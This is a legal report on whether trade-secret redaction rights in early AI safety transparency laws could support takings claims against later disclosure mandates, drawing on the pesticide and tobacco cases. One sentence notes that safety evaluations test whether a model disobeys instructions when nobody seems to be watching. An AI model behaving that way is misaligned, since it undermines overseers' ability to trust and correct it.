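# Early confidentiality rules for AI safety data and the power to require disclosure later

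## What AI developers keep secret, and the legal terms the question turns on

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The first American state laws written for them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require them to publish documents about how they guard against catastrophic risk, meaning events such as mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Both laws let the companies redact, or remove, trade secrets from those documents before publication.

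That permission may have effects that outlast the laws themselves, because a rule that lets a company withhold safety information now may give it a legal claim against a later rule that requires disclosure. American courts treat a trade secret as a kind of property, and when a regulation destroys property, they consider, among other things, what the owner could fairly have expected. Julius Hattingh made this argument in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025), when he was a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School and several of the state bills were still in draft. The argument depends on a few legal terms with fairly exact meanings, and on some facts about what AI companies test and publish.

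### Tests, system cards and what stays inside

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. A team might test whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, or whether it disobeys instructions when nobody seems to be watching. Here, "evaluation results" means the findings and the records behind them, from headline scores to logs of individual test runs.

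Developers publish a selection of this in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, presents the company's pre-release tests by area. In the summary, the company concludes that the model is not more capable overall than its Claude Fable 5 and showed no new worrying alignment properties. These cards can be very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

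Developers still keep a lot secret. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods of the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. Few people would expect a company to give these away. Whether to disclose the evidence behind a safety conclusion is a harder question. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a risk report with a section on automated research and development, the prospect of AI speeding up AI research. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed that section. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared but did not publish an internal review of the report, some results of internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the questions from an internal survey on model use. METR had also seen five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version.

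METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found the survey to be weak evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. The question list, which was relevant to this judgment, was withheld from the public report.

Some test results may never be published. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for more uniform reporting, would have evaluators disclose whether they tested earlier versions of a model and left the results out, and what legal or strategic constraints limited publication. It uses the phrase "file-drawer" risk, which comes from the old complaint that scientists publish the studies that worked and leave the rest in a drawer. Companies also differ in what they commit to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' written commitments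 to share information and gave Anthropic the top mark, 77%. OpenAI and Microsoft each got 64%, Google DeepMind got 43%, and the lowest score was zero. The scores measure commitments as they stood in late 2025, and the companies' conduct may differ.

### When a secret is a trade secret

Under the federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), all forms of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information can be trade secrets if they meet two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value of its own because other people, who could profit from it, do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Keeping information quiet is therefore not enough to make it a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model definition from the federal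 appeals court for the western states, has three elements because it lists actual secrecy separately.

A restaurant's sauce recipe illustrates the conditions. If the restaurant prints the recipe on its menu, the recipe is not secret. If the cook locks it in a safe but the sauce is only melted butter, no competitor would pay for the secret. A recipe meets the test if it is locked away and rivals would want to copy it.

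Trade secret protection is strong while it lasts but easy to lose. A rival may work out a secret recipe by tasting the sauce, since the federal definition of "improper means" excludes reverse engineering. Protection also ends when the secret is published, whereas a patent holder publishes the invention and keeps the right. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a U.S. Supreme Court case about pesticide test data, explains that a trade secret's value lies in the competitive advantage its owner gets from exclusive access. Once others have the data, that advantage is gone, even if the owner can still use the data.

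Musser (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that trade secrecy is often the only legal protection available to AI companies. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, lack the human author that copyright requires. Patents require an invention that the applicant can define with some precision, but much progress in AI comes from better data selection, more computing power and accumulated know-how.

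### The recipe in the inspector's file

Suppose the sauce maker wants to sell the sauce in shops, and a food inspector must see the recipe before approving it. The copy the maker gives the inspector is submitted data, meaning information held by a government body. The maker's notebook on forty failed batches stays in the kitchen, so it is retained data.

Years later people fall ill, and legislators want the recipe and the notebook made public. The government already has the recipe on file and can release it. Whether the maker has a grievance depends largely on the terms under which it handed the recipe over. Legislators at the time may have promised confidentiality, said nothing about it, or reserved the right to publish. The maker never handed over the notebook, so no such terms exist. Legislators would have to order the maker to publish it, and the maker would need some other reason for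 having expected the law to let it stay secret.

A member of the public might also request the file under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people access to federal agency records, subject to exceptions. Exemption 4 covers business information. The Department of Justice, in its guide to the act, divides this information into two categories: trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that comes from a person and is privileged or confidential. "Trade secret" has a narrower meaning here than in the federal definition above. In 1983, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided that for this purpose the information must be a secret and commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device, and must relate directly to how the owner makes the product. The recipe would qualify. A study of how customers like the sauce probably would not, so its owner would have to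 rely on the second, much larger category.

The Supreme Court changed the meaning of "confidential" in that second category in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Before then, a submitter usually had to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that requirement. It held that information is confidential at least where the owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy, but it left open whether the assurance is necessary. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies that an assurance can be implied, for instance by a long habit of protecting similar records. It also advises that information is not confidential if the agency gave notice, before receiving it, that it would publish it. An assurance of privacy or a notice of publication on the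 inspector's form could therefore settle whether the information is confidential.

Exemption 4 applies only to records that a federal agency holds, so it does not cover the notebook. It is also an ordinary statute, which Congress can amend. The sauce maker has to turn to the Constitution for a limit on what Congress or a state may do.

### The Takings Clause and the two ways to invoke it

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". The Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) explains that this text implies the government may take property if it compensates the owner, and that the same limit binds the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. For example, the government may buy a farm for a new road even if the farmer doesn't want to sell.

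A regulatory taking is less plain. The government leaves the owner in possession but burdens the property so heavily that a court treats the rule as a taking. The Supreme Court accepted the idea in 1922, in a case about coal mining under houses, with the remark that a regulation can go "too far". The usual test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal put a 53-story office building on top of it. The Court looked at three factors:

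- the economic impact of the rule on the owner;
- how far the rule interferes with the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, that is, whether the owner could fairly rely on the law as it stood when investing;
- the character of the government's action, where a physical invasion favors the owner and a general program that spreads benefits and burdens favors the government.

The railroad company lost, in part because it could still earn a reasonable return from the station as it was. Courts weigh the factors case by case, without a formula. Musser remarks that the meaning of the third factor is often mysterious.

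The second factor matters most for trade secrets. An expectation has to be more than the owner's private hope. In *Monsanto*, the U.S. Supreme Court found that this factor alone decided the question for some of the company's data. The sauce maker would have trouble claiming surprise if the food inspector's form had warned that the agency might publish recipes, but would have a much stronger claim if the form had guaranteed secrecy.

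A per se taking is rarer and requires no weighing of factors, so compensation is due whatever the public purpose and however small the loss. One kind is physical occupation. In 1982 the Supreme Court found a taking where a law made landlords accept cable television equipment that filled about one and a half cubic feet. Another is a rule that leaves land with no economically beneficial use. The owner of a secret recipe can try to argue that forced disclosure is a taking of this second kind, since a published secret is worth nothing *as a secret*. How well that argument works is unsettled. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knew of nobody who had won on a per se theory in a trade secret case. Musser points out that one judge accepted the theory in a 2002 decision on tobacco ingredients, while the other judge in the majority used the *Penn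 Central* factors. This is consistent with Hattingh's statement, because a single judge's view is not a ruling of the court.

Elon Musk's company xAI has pleaded both kinds of taking in a lawsuit it filed in December 2025 to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. In March 2026 the trial court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret. An appeal was pending in July, when Swift (2026) reported that xAI compares the information to the formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters compare it to an ingredient label.

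### Five premises

AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. Hattingh's worry of September 2025 concerned bills that do have one, in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. The essay does not number its steps, but the argument needs five:

1. Some evaluation results are trade secrets.
2. Trade secrets are property under the Constitution.
3. Early rules that protect trade secrets without qualification lead developers to expect that the secrecy will last.
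4. A later law that compels disclosure would defeat that expectation.
5. The resulting claim would deter legislators from passing the later law, or stop it in court.

The argument fails if any one of them fails. The rest of the report tests each one, first against decisions about pesticide, tobacco and drug data, and then against the AI rules.

Hattingh supports the first premise with the broad legal definition of a trade secret. Even the fact that a developer has reached some capability could qualify, if the company guards it and rivals would gain from knowing it. Methods could qualify too. Hattingh imagines an efficient new testing procedure that a competitor could rebuild after hearing only its basic idea. In that case, the developer might redact the whole procedure and still comply with the law.

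The second premise rests on *Monsanto*, which remains the leading authority. The early AI rules bear on the third, because the draft bills let developers redact whatever they thought necessary to protect their trade secrets and contained no procedure for testing whether a redaction was justified. Hattingh argues that a developer could come to assume that information that qualifies as a trade secret will always be safe from disclosure, even when the danger to the public is extreme. On the fourth premise, Hattingh cites *Monsanto*, where the government had guaranteed secrecy by statute, and the tobacco case, where the court found that legal tradition supported a reasonable expectation without any express promise.

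The fifth premise has a stronger and a weaker form. In the stronger form, a court might block a disclosure law outright. In the weaker form, the law might survive but require the state to compensate owners, and legislators might decide that this is too expensive. Hattingh says only that the exemptions "could weaken the authority of states to impose more stringent disclosure rules". Hattingh grants that a taking need not invalidate a law if the state gives owners a way to seek compensation, and that a state may be able to present disclosure as a condition that companies accept in return for some benefit.

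Hattingh returned to the subject in January 2026, writing that trade secrets are strongest against transparency rules where legal expectations are well established, and that in an industry as new as AI those expectations are still forming. Hattingh therefore wanted legislators to write a public-interest limit into the trade secret exemption at the outset, before developers could point to years of reliance.

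## Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto: three periods of pesticide data, three answers

The idea that a secrecy rule can limit what later legislators can do comes mostly from one Supreme Court decision about pesticides. Congress changed the rules on pesticide safety studies twice between 1947 and 1978, and Monsanto, a chemical company, had sent the government studies under all three versions of the law. When Monsanto sued, the Court considered what the company could fairly have expected in each period, and it did not reach the same answer each time.

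### The 1947 law and the data nobody mentioned

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) began in 1947 as a labeling law. A company had to register a pesticide with the Department of Agriculture before selling it in interstate commerce, and the department could ask for the formula and for the tests behind the claims on the label. The act forbade officials to disclose formulas but did not address the disclosure of health and safety data.

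In practice the department kept the studies confidential, and in *Monsanto Co. v. Acting Adm'r, United States EPA* (1983), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found that this had been its policy for as long as it ran the program. For much of that time it had little to protect. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over the program in 1970 and later defended the law in the Supreme Court. According to its *Brief for the appellant*, the department had asked for only limited data for many years. By 1971 manufacturers were telling Congress that stricter criteria forced them to submit more extensive and more expensive studies.

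Manufacturers also worried that competitors would save a lot of money by getting products approved based on tests that other companies had paid for. Most applications were for products much like ones already on the market, which officials called "me-too" applications. In 1972 the manufacturers' trade association told a Senate subcommittee that officials were approving such products based on other companies' tests, without any authority in the statute, and it asked Congress for a right to exclusive use of test data.

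From then on, two questions were mixed up: whether outsiders could read a company's studies, and whether the agency could use those studies, without disclosing them, to approve a competitor's product. The AI disclosure rules raise the first question, but most of the pesticide litigation and all the payments described below concerned the second.

### The promise of 1972

In 1972, Congress rewrote FIFRA to require the EPA to find that a pesticide would not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment" before registering it. The amendments also dealt with confidentiality for the first time. An applicant could mark any part of its submission that it considered a trade secret or commercial or financial information. The EPA could not publish anything it judged to contain or relate to trade secrets or confidential business information. If the agency disagreed with a company's marking and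 wanted to release the material, it had to notify the company, which then had thirty days to go to court.

The same scheme limited when the EPA could use one company's data to support a competitor's application. The competitor had to offer reasonable compensation, and the EPA could not use trade secrets unless their owner agreed.

Congress had considered a looser version, a Senate compromise that would have let the EPA release trade secrets to protect the public health, according to the appendix on legislative history in *Chevron Chemical Co. v. Costle* (N.D. Cal. 1978). The joint committee that settled the final text removed this exception. Hattingh recommends that today's legislators include a public-interest limit, which is roughly the clause Congress dropped in 1972.

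### How "trade secret" came to cover safety studies

The 1972 amendments did not define "trade secret". The EPA read the term narrowly, to cover only formulas, manufacturing and quality-control methods, and applications still under review. Under that reading, an ordinary toxicity study was never a trade secret. In 1976 the agency began notifying manufacturers by mail that it would release their test data on the thirty-first day unless they sued. Chevron received notices about four of its products that summer and sued.

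The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the EPA in January 1978, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri did the same two months later in *Mobay Chemical Corp. v. Costle*. Both courts concluded that Congress meant "trade secret" as defined in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American common law. Under that definition, a trade secret can be any compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. A safety study can qualify because a competitor could use it to register a rival product, particularly abroad, without paying for the tests.

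In these two decisions, the courts rejected the EPA's blanket rule that safety studies could never be trade secrets and told the agency to decide case by case. Neither court declared the studies trade secrets, despite the decisions' reputation for doing so. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri listed six considerations, including how much the data cost, how widely outsiders knew them and how easily a competitor could reproduce them. It added that data might well not qualify if the methods and protocols were well known and widely available.

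The case-by-case rule was nonetheless enough to stop the system. The EPA had a huge volume of studies on file and complained that examining them line by line would be unmanageable. The California court answered that inconvenience did not excuse disregarding the law. *Data Use and Compensation Under FIFRA* (Safir and Reagan, 1984), an article by two Washington lawyers, reports that many companies then marked their test data as trade secrets. The EPA could not use marked data for anyone else's application until it made a formal decision, which the company could challenge in court. A federal appeals court later remarked that registration of new pesticides "simply ground to a halt". The promise of 1972 therefore disrupted registration well before any court had found a taking, because the exemption was broad and undefined and the agency could apply it only one document at a time.

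### The reversal of 1978

Congress responded with the Federal Pesticide Act of 1978. A new provision opened to the public all information about the objectives, methods, results and significance of any test on a registered pesticide, and about the pesticide's effects on living things and its behavior in the environment. This applied even to trade secrets.

The provision exempted manufacturing and quality-control processes and certain details about inert ingredients, the substances that dilute or stabilize the active chemical. The EPA could release those only after determining that disclosure was necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. The agency also could not knowingly give the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent, and people who wanted to inspect a study had to affirm that they were not acting for such a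 company. Congress was trying to let farmworkers and environmental groups read the studies while keeping the data from the companies most able to exploit it.

The 1978 act also replaced the old rules on reliance:

- For a pesticide with a new active ingredient, registered after September 30, 1978, the original company got ten years of exclusive use, counted from registration.
- For other data submitted after 1969, a competitor could rely on the data within fifteen years of their submission if it offered to pay. If the companies could not agree on a price, either could demand binding arbitration.
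- Once those periods ran out, and for anything submitted before 1970, the EPA could rely on the data freely.

These changes applied to studies already in the agency's files, including those companies had submitted while the 1972 promise was in force. Monsanto based its complaint on this.

### Monsanto's files and the trial

Monsanto told the trial court that it had spent more than $23.6 million developing the data it submitted under FIFRA, and the court accepted the figure as a fair approximation. That sum was part of a larger investment. A typical company spent $5 million to $15 million a year for several years to find a commercial candidate, and it could wait 14 to 22 years for a return. The average manufacturer tested 20,000 chemicals for each one it sold, while Monsanto tested 10,000. Monsanto guarded its data closely and used them to develop further products.

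By 1983, federal courts in three circuits had rejected the claim that the government's reliance on a company's data was a taking. Safir and Reagan describe the courts' differing reasons. One appeals court found that companies had no property right to stop the government from consulting its own files. A trial court in Washington, D.C., thought the 1978 act had only reduced the value of the data. Judges were more cautious about publication. In *Pennwalt Corp. v. EPA* (1981), according to the Environmental Law Reporter, a Pennsylvania court let the EPA use a company's studies but forbade it to disclose trade secrets.

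The Missouri court went further than any of them. It held that the reliance provision gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense" and that publication destroyed Monsanto's property. It saw little public benefit to offset this loss, reasoning that the label and the EPA's decision to register the product gave the public all the assurance it needed. The court declared the 1978 provisions unconstitutional and permanently barred the EPA from enforcing them. The government appealed directly to the Supreme Court.

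### Why a trade secret is property

The U.S. Supreme Court held that an interest in keeping safety data secret can be property protected by the Takings Clause, rejecting the government's argument to the contrary. All eight participating justices joined this part of the opinion. Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote it, reasoned that the Constitution does not itself create property but other sources of law do, and Missouri law treated trade secrets as property. Trade secrets also share features with other property. An owner can assign one or place it in a trust, and it passes to the trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. The Court had already protected other intangible interests, such as liens and contracts.

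As a fallback, the EPA argued that federal law displaced any property rights Missouri law gave, because a national registration scheme should apply to all data alike. The Court replied that if Congress could cancel state property rights this way, the Takings Clause would have "lost all vitality".

The holding has two limits that matter for AI. First, the property right extends only as far as the owner's efforts to protect the secret, and it disappears if the owner reveals the information to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. Second, the Court did not have to decide whether a toxicity study is a trade secret, because Monsanto and the EPA had agreed before trial that much of the data contained or related to trade secrets. *Monsanto* is therefore only weak authority that safety test results are trade secrets, although it is strong authority that trade secrets are property.

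### One factor, three periods

To decide whether there had been a taking, the Court relied mainly on one *Penn Central* factor, reasonable investment-backed expectation. What Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each study depended on whether the law at the time promised confidentiality, did not address it, or allowed the government to disclose the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What FIFRA provided at that time | Would disclosure under the 1978 act be a taking? |
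|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Silence: no provision on disclosing safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Promise: no release of designated trade secrets | Possibly, on five conditions |
| After September 30, 1978 | Reservation: most safety data open to the public | No |

The data Monsanto submitted after September 1978 were the simplest case. Monsanto knew from the statute that the EPA could publish most of what it submitted, and it submitted the data anyway because it wanted registrations. The Court wrote that if a company knows the conditions, and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest, a voluntary submission in exchange for the benefits of registration "can hardly be called a taking".

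Monsanto objected that the government was making it give up a right in exchange for a benefit. The Court answered that the government could clearly regulate the sale of pesticides, and that Monsanto had kept expanding its research and submitting data since 1978. In a footnote, it added that the company could skip registration and sell only in foreign markets.

This reasoning relies on an exchange in which Monsanto submitted its data and got a valuable benefit, permission to sell its product in the United States. It would give less support to a government that demands information without offering a license or some other benefit.

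The data from the middle period were different because Congress had made a commitment. The Court repeatedly used the word "explicit" for it. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute assured companies that the EPA would neither publish their trade secrets nor use them for a competitor without consent, and this was enough to support a reasonable expectation. The Court held that the EPA's use or disclosure of such data would be a taking if all of these conditions held:

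1. Monsanto submitted the data between October 22, 1972 and September 30, 1978.
2. The data were trade secrets under Missouri law.
3. Monsanto designated them as trade secrets when it submitted them.
4. The use or disclosure conflicts with the explicit assurance of confidentiality or exclusive use in the statute of that period.
5. Arbitration does not adequately compensate Monsanto for the data's lost market value.

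Under the third and fourth conditions, a company that forgot to mark a study had no claim. Marking alone was not enough, because the Court described the assurance as covering data that both the company and the EPA had determined to be trade secrets. The fifth condition makes sense mainly for reliance by competitors, because the 1978 act provided arbitration only for reliance and no payment for publication.

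In 1975 Congress extended the 1972 protections back to data submitted since January 1970, but in a footnote the Court refused to give Monsanto the benefit of this change. The Court looked at what the company expected when it submitted the data, and in 1970 and 1971 Monsanto had no promise to rely on. On this reasoning, a legislature that adds a confidentiality guarantee later does not create an expectation for information the government already holds.

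### The Trade Secrets Act and Justice O'Connor's objection

The justices disagreed only about the oldest data. Before 1972, FIFRA did not address disclosure, but the Trade Secrets Act made it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets learned on the job unless the law authorized it. The Court had held in 1979 that the act covers formal agency decisions as well as leaks. In Monsanto, it acknowledged that no law before 1972 gave the EPA authority to disclose the company's data, so an official who published the data then would apparently have broken the law.

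The majority still found that Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy. It reasoned that the Trade Secrets Act does not assure companies that the data they hand over will stay secret, and that without an express promise Monsanto could not count on the EPA to keep its data confidential forever. Pesticides had long attracted public concern and heavy regulation. The government had not yet taken a position on releasing safety data, and there was a substantial possibility that it would favor disclosure once it considered the matter.

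The act's wording gives the majority some support, because it punishes only disclosure that is "not authorized by law", and Congress can authorize disclosure at any time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted this in 1978 and also doubted that a company could use the act to block a release.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would have found that publishing the pre-1972 data was a taking. She pointed out that publication had been illegal and that the department had never regularly published such data. The trial court had found that the department had a policy of keeping it confidential. She thought it hard to imagine that a company in that position would not have formed a very firm expectation that its secrets were safe.

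O'Connor then challenged the majority's view that heavy regulation made secrecy unreasonable to expect before 1972 but not afterward. The 1972 amendments did not loosen regulation, so she argued that they should not have made secrecy any more reasonable to expect. The confidentiality provision that Congress added that year penalized disclosure only when someone acted with intent to defraud, whereas the Trade Secrets Act threatened criminal punishment. She saw no reason for the weaker rule to create a stronger expectation of secrecy. The only explanation she could find was that the 1972 provision appeared near the rest of the pesticide law in the United States Code. She thought it strange to suppose that a company "well served by lawyers" could rely on a guarantee only if it appeared there.

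O'Connor seems plainly right about what Monsanto actually expected. Her point about wording is also difficult to answer, because Congress could repeal the 1972 provision as easily as it could authorize disclosure under the Trade Secrets Act. The best defense of the majority, which it did not spell out, is that the 1972 amendments addressed the companies, which could mark their data, receive notice and go to court, while the Trade Secrets Act addressed federal employees and gave companies nothing to do. It is reasonable to call the first a promise to the submitter and the second a rule of conduct for officials, although a company might not have noticed the difference.

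Seven justices rejected O'Connor's view, so under *Monsanto* a takings claim needs an express assurance of confidentiality, and a habit of secrecy or a general statute against leaks is not enough. This helps legislators who want to be able to require disclosure later, but the rule is not fully settled, because the appeals court in the 2002 tobacco case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, found a taking without such an assurance.

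### Which losses count

Another footnote in *Monsanto* may prove as important for AI as anything in the main text. A trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives its owner over competitors, so only the loss of that advantage can count as a taking. If the EPA publishes a study showing that a weedkiller has harmful side effects and farmers stop buying it, the company may lose a great deal of money, but the Court held that this loss "cannot constitute the taking of a trade secret". Sales fall because customers have learned something true about the product, and no competitor has gained an advantage from the company's research.

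By this reasoning, an AI developer would have no claim for customers lost because a published test result shows that its model gives dangerous help to would-be bomb makers, but it may have one if the publication also reveals a testing method that competitors can copy. The two harms can be hard to separate in practice, because a single document can cause both.

### The Court upheld the law

In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court found "no constitutional infirmity" in the challenged provisions of the disclosure law. It vacated the trial court's judgment, including the permanent injunction, and sent the case back. People who remember the case as one in which forced disclosure was a taking sometimes wrongly conclude that the Court struck down the law.

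The law could stand because the Takings Clause requires only public use and payment. The Court first held that any taking here would be for public use. It said Congress could decide how much the public should know about pesticides, and that disclosure could serve as a check on the EPA's decisions and let people judge the risks of using a product. It therefore rejected the trial court's view that a label gave the public enough information.

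The Court then considered whether Monsanto could seek compensation under the Tucker Act, which lets people sue the United States for money, including on constitutional claims. The trial court thought that FIFRA had withdrawn this remedy. The Supreme Court held that Congress must withdraw it clearly and had not done so. Because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterward, it was not entitled to an order stopping the EPA beforehand.

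In the last footnote, the Court emphasized that nothing in its opinion prohibited the EPA from using or disclosing Monsanto's data as the 1978 act allowed. At most, the company might have a claim for money over a limited class of data. Within weeks of the decision, Reed (1984), in *The Supreme Court and Environmental Law*, counted the case as a government victory and wrote that it recognized potential property rights in safety data but made them "difficult to establish".

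At least where the federal government is disclosing the data, *Monsanto* therefore gives little support to the stronger fear about early AI secrecy rules, that a court might block a later disclosure law outright. The Tucker Act covers only claims against the United States, so a claim against California or New York would need a different route to payment. A weaker fear remains, that legislators might hesitate if they thought publishing old files would expose the Treasury to large claims. The decision doesn't indicate how large those claims could be, because the record contained no findings about what Monsanto's trade secrets were worth.

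### Union Carbide and the price of a study

The industry next attacked the arbitration scheme. Thirteen large manufacturers argued that Article III of the Constitution, which reserves the judicial power for judges with life tenure, barred Congress from sending compensation disputes to private arbitrators whose decisions courts could hardly review. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the scheme in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* (1985), in an opinion by Justice O'Connor.

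A remark in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985) goes a little further than *Monsanto*. The Court wrote that companies that submit data knowing about the 1978 rules "can claim no property interest under state law" in data subject to the reliance provision. An owner loses a trade secret by revealing it to someone with no duty to protect it. In *Monsanto*, the government's reservation of power defeated the company's expectation of confidentiality, but under the later remark it keeps the property right itself from surviving submission. The company loses either way, but a court has less to balance if there is no property right.

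The case also shows how valuable these studies could be to a competitor. Stauffer Chemical had developed two weedkiller ingredients, butylate and EPTC. PPG Industries relied on Stauffer's data to register products containing them, and the companies went to arbitration. The proceedings lasted many months and produced 2,700 pages of transcript. The arbitrators issued their award in June 1983, and Stauffer claimed it fell short by some $50 million.

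*Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*, a 1986 law journal note, explains why the parties disagreed so widely. The statute did not tell arbitrators how to set a price. Newcomers wanted to pay a share of what the tests had cost, and original owners wanted a share of what the data were worth to the newcomer. PPG's equal share of the cost was about $1.5 million. Relying on Stauffer's data let PPG reach the market five years earlier, and the arbitrators valued that head start at about $14 million. They based Stauffer's compensation on value, an approach the note criticizes as contrary to what Congress intended.

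The note counted only two arbitration awards under the scheme at that point, too few to show a going rate, and the Stauffer numbers differ by a factor of nine or more depending on the theory. That spread is probably the most useful fact here for estimating the cost of a future disclosure law, since it suggests that legislators could not reliably predict that cost. However, competitors paid these sums for reliance, no taxpayer money was involved, and neither award concerned the public's right to read a study.

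### Did anyone get paid for public disclosure?

FIFRA offers no payment for publication, so an owner of data from the 1972–78 period would have had to sue the government for compensation in the Claims Court, which then heard such suits. No record of the government paying an owner for publication has come to light. Neither of the Supreme Court's opinions mentions such a payment, and the 1986 note discusses only payments between companies. This is weak evidence that none was ever made, because a judgment could have come later and a settlement might have gone unpublished.

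According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the thirteen companies in *Union Carbide* agreed to drop their taking claims but kept an argument that disclosing their pre-1978 data violated due process. The U.S. Supreme Court described the agreement a little differently, saying it left the companies able to sue in the Court of Claims. Reed notes that the trial court in *Union Carbide* had held the disclosure provision constitutional in 1983.

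An owner claiming compensation would also have had trouble proving how much competitive advantage it lost because the public could read a study. The 1978 act barred the EPA from knowingly giving the data to multinational pesticide companies, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found that most of Monsanto's research competitors were such companies. The judge doubted that the bar would work, and the EPA came close to admitting that some data could still reach multinationals, for example if one bought an American company that already had them. But to the extent that the bar worked, the owner of a published study would have had little loss to prove.

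## When no promise was made: tobacco ingredients, drug prices and later takings cases

Monsanto lost its claim over its oldest pesticide studies because the government had never promised to keep them secret. In 2002 tobacco companies won a takings case without any such promise. Monsanto had already given its studies to the government, but the tobacco companies had not yet disclosed their recipes. Much of the disagreement since then is about how important that difference should be.

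### The Massachusetts ingredient law

Massachusetts's 1996 Disclosure Act required makers of cigarettes, snuff and chewing tobacco to send the state health department a yearly list of each brand's ingredients, in descending order of quantity, leaving out only tobacco, water and reconstituted tobacco sheet. A list became public if the department had a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that publication "could reduce risks to public health" and the attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. Regulations then gave companies sixty days' notice, during which they could withdraw a brand from the state, change its recipe or sue to suspend publication.

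According to the record in the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), only a few people in each tobacco company knew the whole formula for a brand, and suppliers shipped ingredients in packages that disguised the contents. Competitors had tried to copy each other's brands by chemical analysis and failed. The companies said that combining chemical analysis with an ordered ingredient list would make copying much easier, and Massachusetts did not dispute this.

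The companies already disclosed some ingredients under other laws. Federal law required a combined list that did not link ingredients to brands or manufacturers. Texas collected ingredients brand by brand but did not publish trade secrets. Minnesota published only whether a product contained certain substances, such as ammonia, arsenic or lead. The companies complied with all of these rules without challenging them, and objected only when Massachusetts claimed the power to publish a brand's whole list.

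The tobacco companies sued before handing over any ingredient list. A federal trial court struck down the reporting rule in 2000, and a divided panel of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, reversed. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion, reheard the case and ruled for the companies by two votes to one.

### Judge Torruella: legal tradition as a source of expectation

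Judge Juan Torruella wrote the lead opinion. Massachusetts argued that its law had never given companies an absolute right to secrecy, since the Restatement of Torts allows the law to require disclosure in the public interest and the state's public records law does not protect secrets that companies must file by law. Torruella replied that such rules show how an owner can lose a trade secret, not whether the secret was property to begin with, and that Massachusetts could not protect trade secrets in general and then deny the same protection to tobacco companies.

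Torruella then considered what the companies could reasonably expect. He thought *Monsanto*'s treatment of silence did not apply, because there the Supreme Court had measured expectations when a company submitted its data, and the tobacco companies had submitted nothing. He instead judged their expectations "in light of the whole of our legal tradition", a phrase he took from Justice Anthony Kennedy. Massachusetts had protected trade secrets since at least 1868. Neither the federal government nor any other state published full ingredient lists by brand. Federal food law let manufacturers group some additives as "spices, flavoring, and coloring".

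Torruella wrote only that he could not hold that the companies had *no* reasonable expectation of secrecy, and later that they had "at least some". Hattingh reads the opinion fairly, but Torruella relied on a legal tradition of court decisions and statutes that had protected trade secrets or stopped short of publishing them. His opinion is therefore poor support for the idea that an industry's habit of keeping quiet is enough to create a reasonable expectation of secrecy.

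Torruella thought the economic loss could be tremendous, since some brands were worth billions of dollars, but he said that this loss and the expectation of secrecy together might not amount to a taking. The deciding factor was the character of the government's action. Massachusetts could publish an entire recipe whenever doing so "could" help, and he thought a state should have to show more than a possible benefit before destroying valuable secrets. He also doubted that full lists would help consumers, because a dangerous additive might be buried in the middle of a long one. By this reasoning, a law allowing the state to publish only the hazardous ingredients would have had a much better chance.

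### Judge Selya: state property law is enough

Judge Bruce Selya agreed with the result but thought Torruella had made the analysis too complicated. He read *Monsanto* to mean that once the owner of a trade secret has a reasonable expectation of secrecy, any government disclosure is a taking that requires payment, whatever the public benefit.

Selya also explained the expectation more simply. State law makes a trade secret property, and "a secret remains a secret when not divulged". Monsanto had needed the 1972 promise only because giving its data to the government would otherwise have ended their secrecy. The tobacco companies had kept their recipes secret, so they needed no promise.

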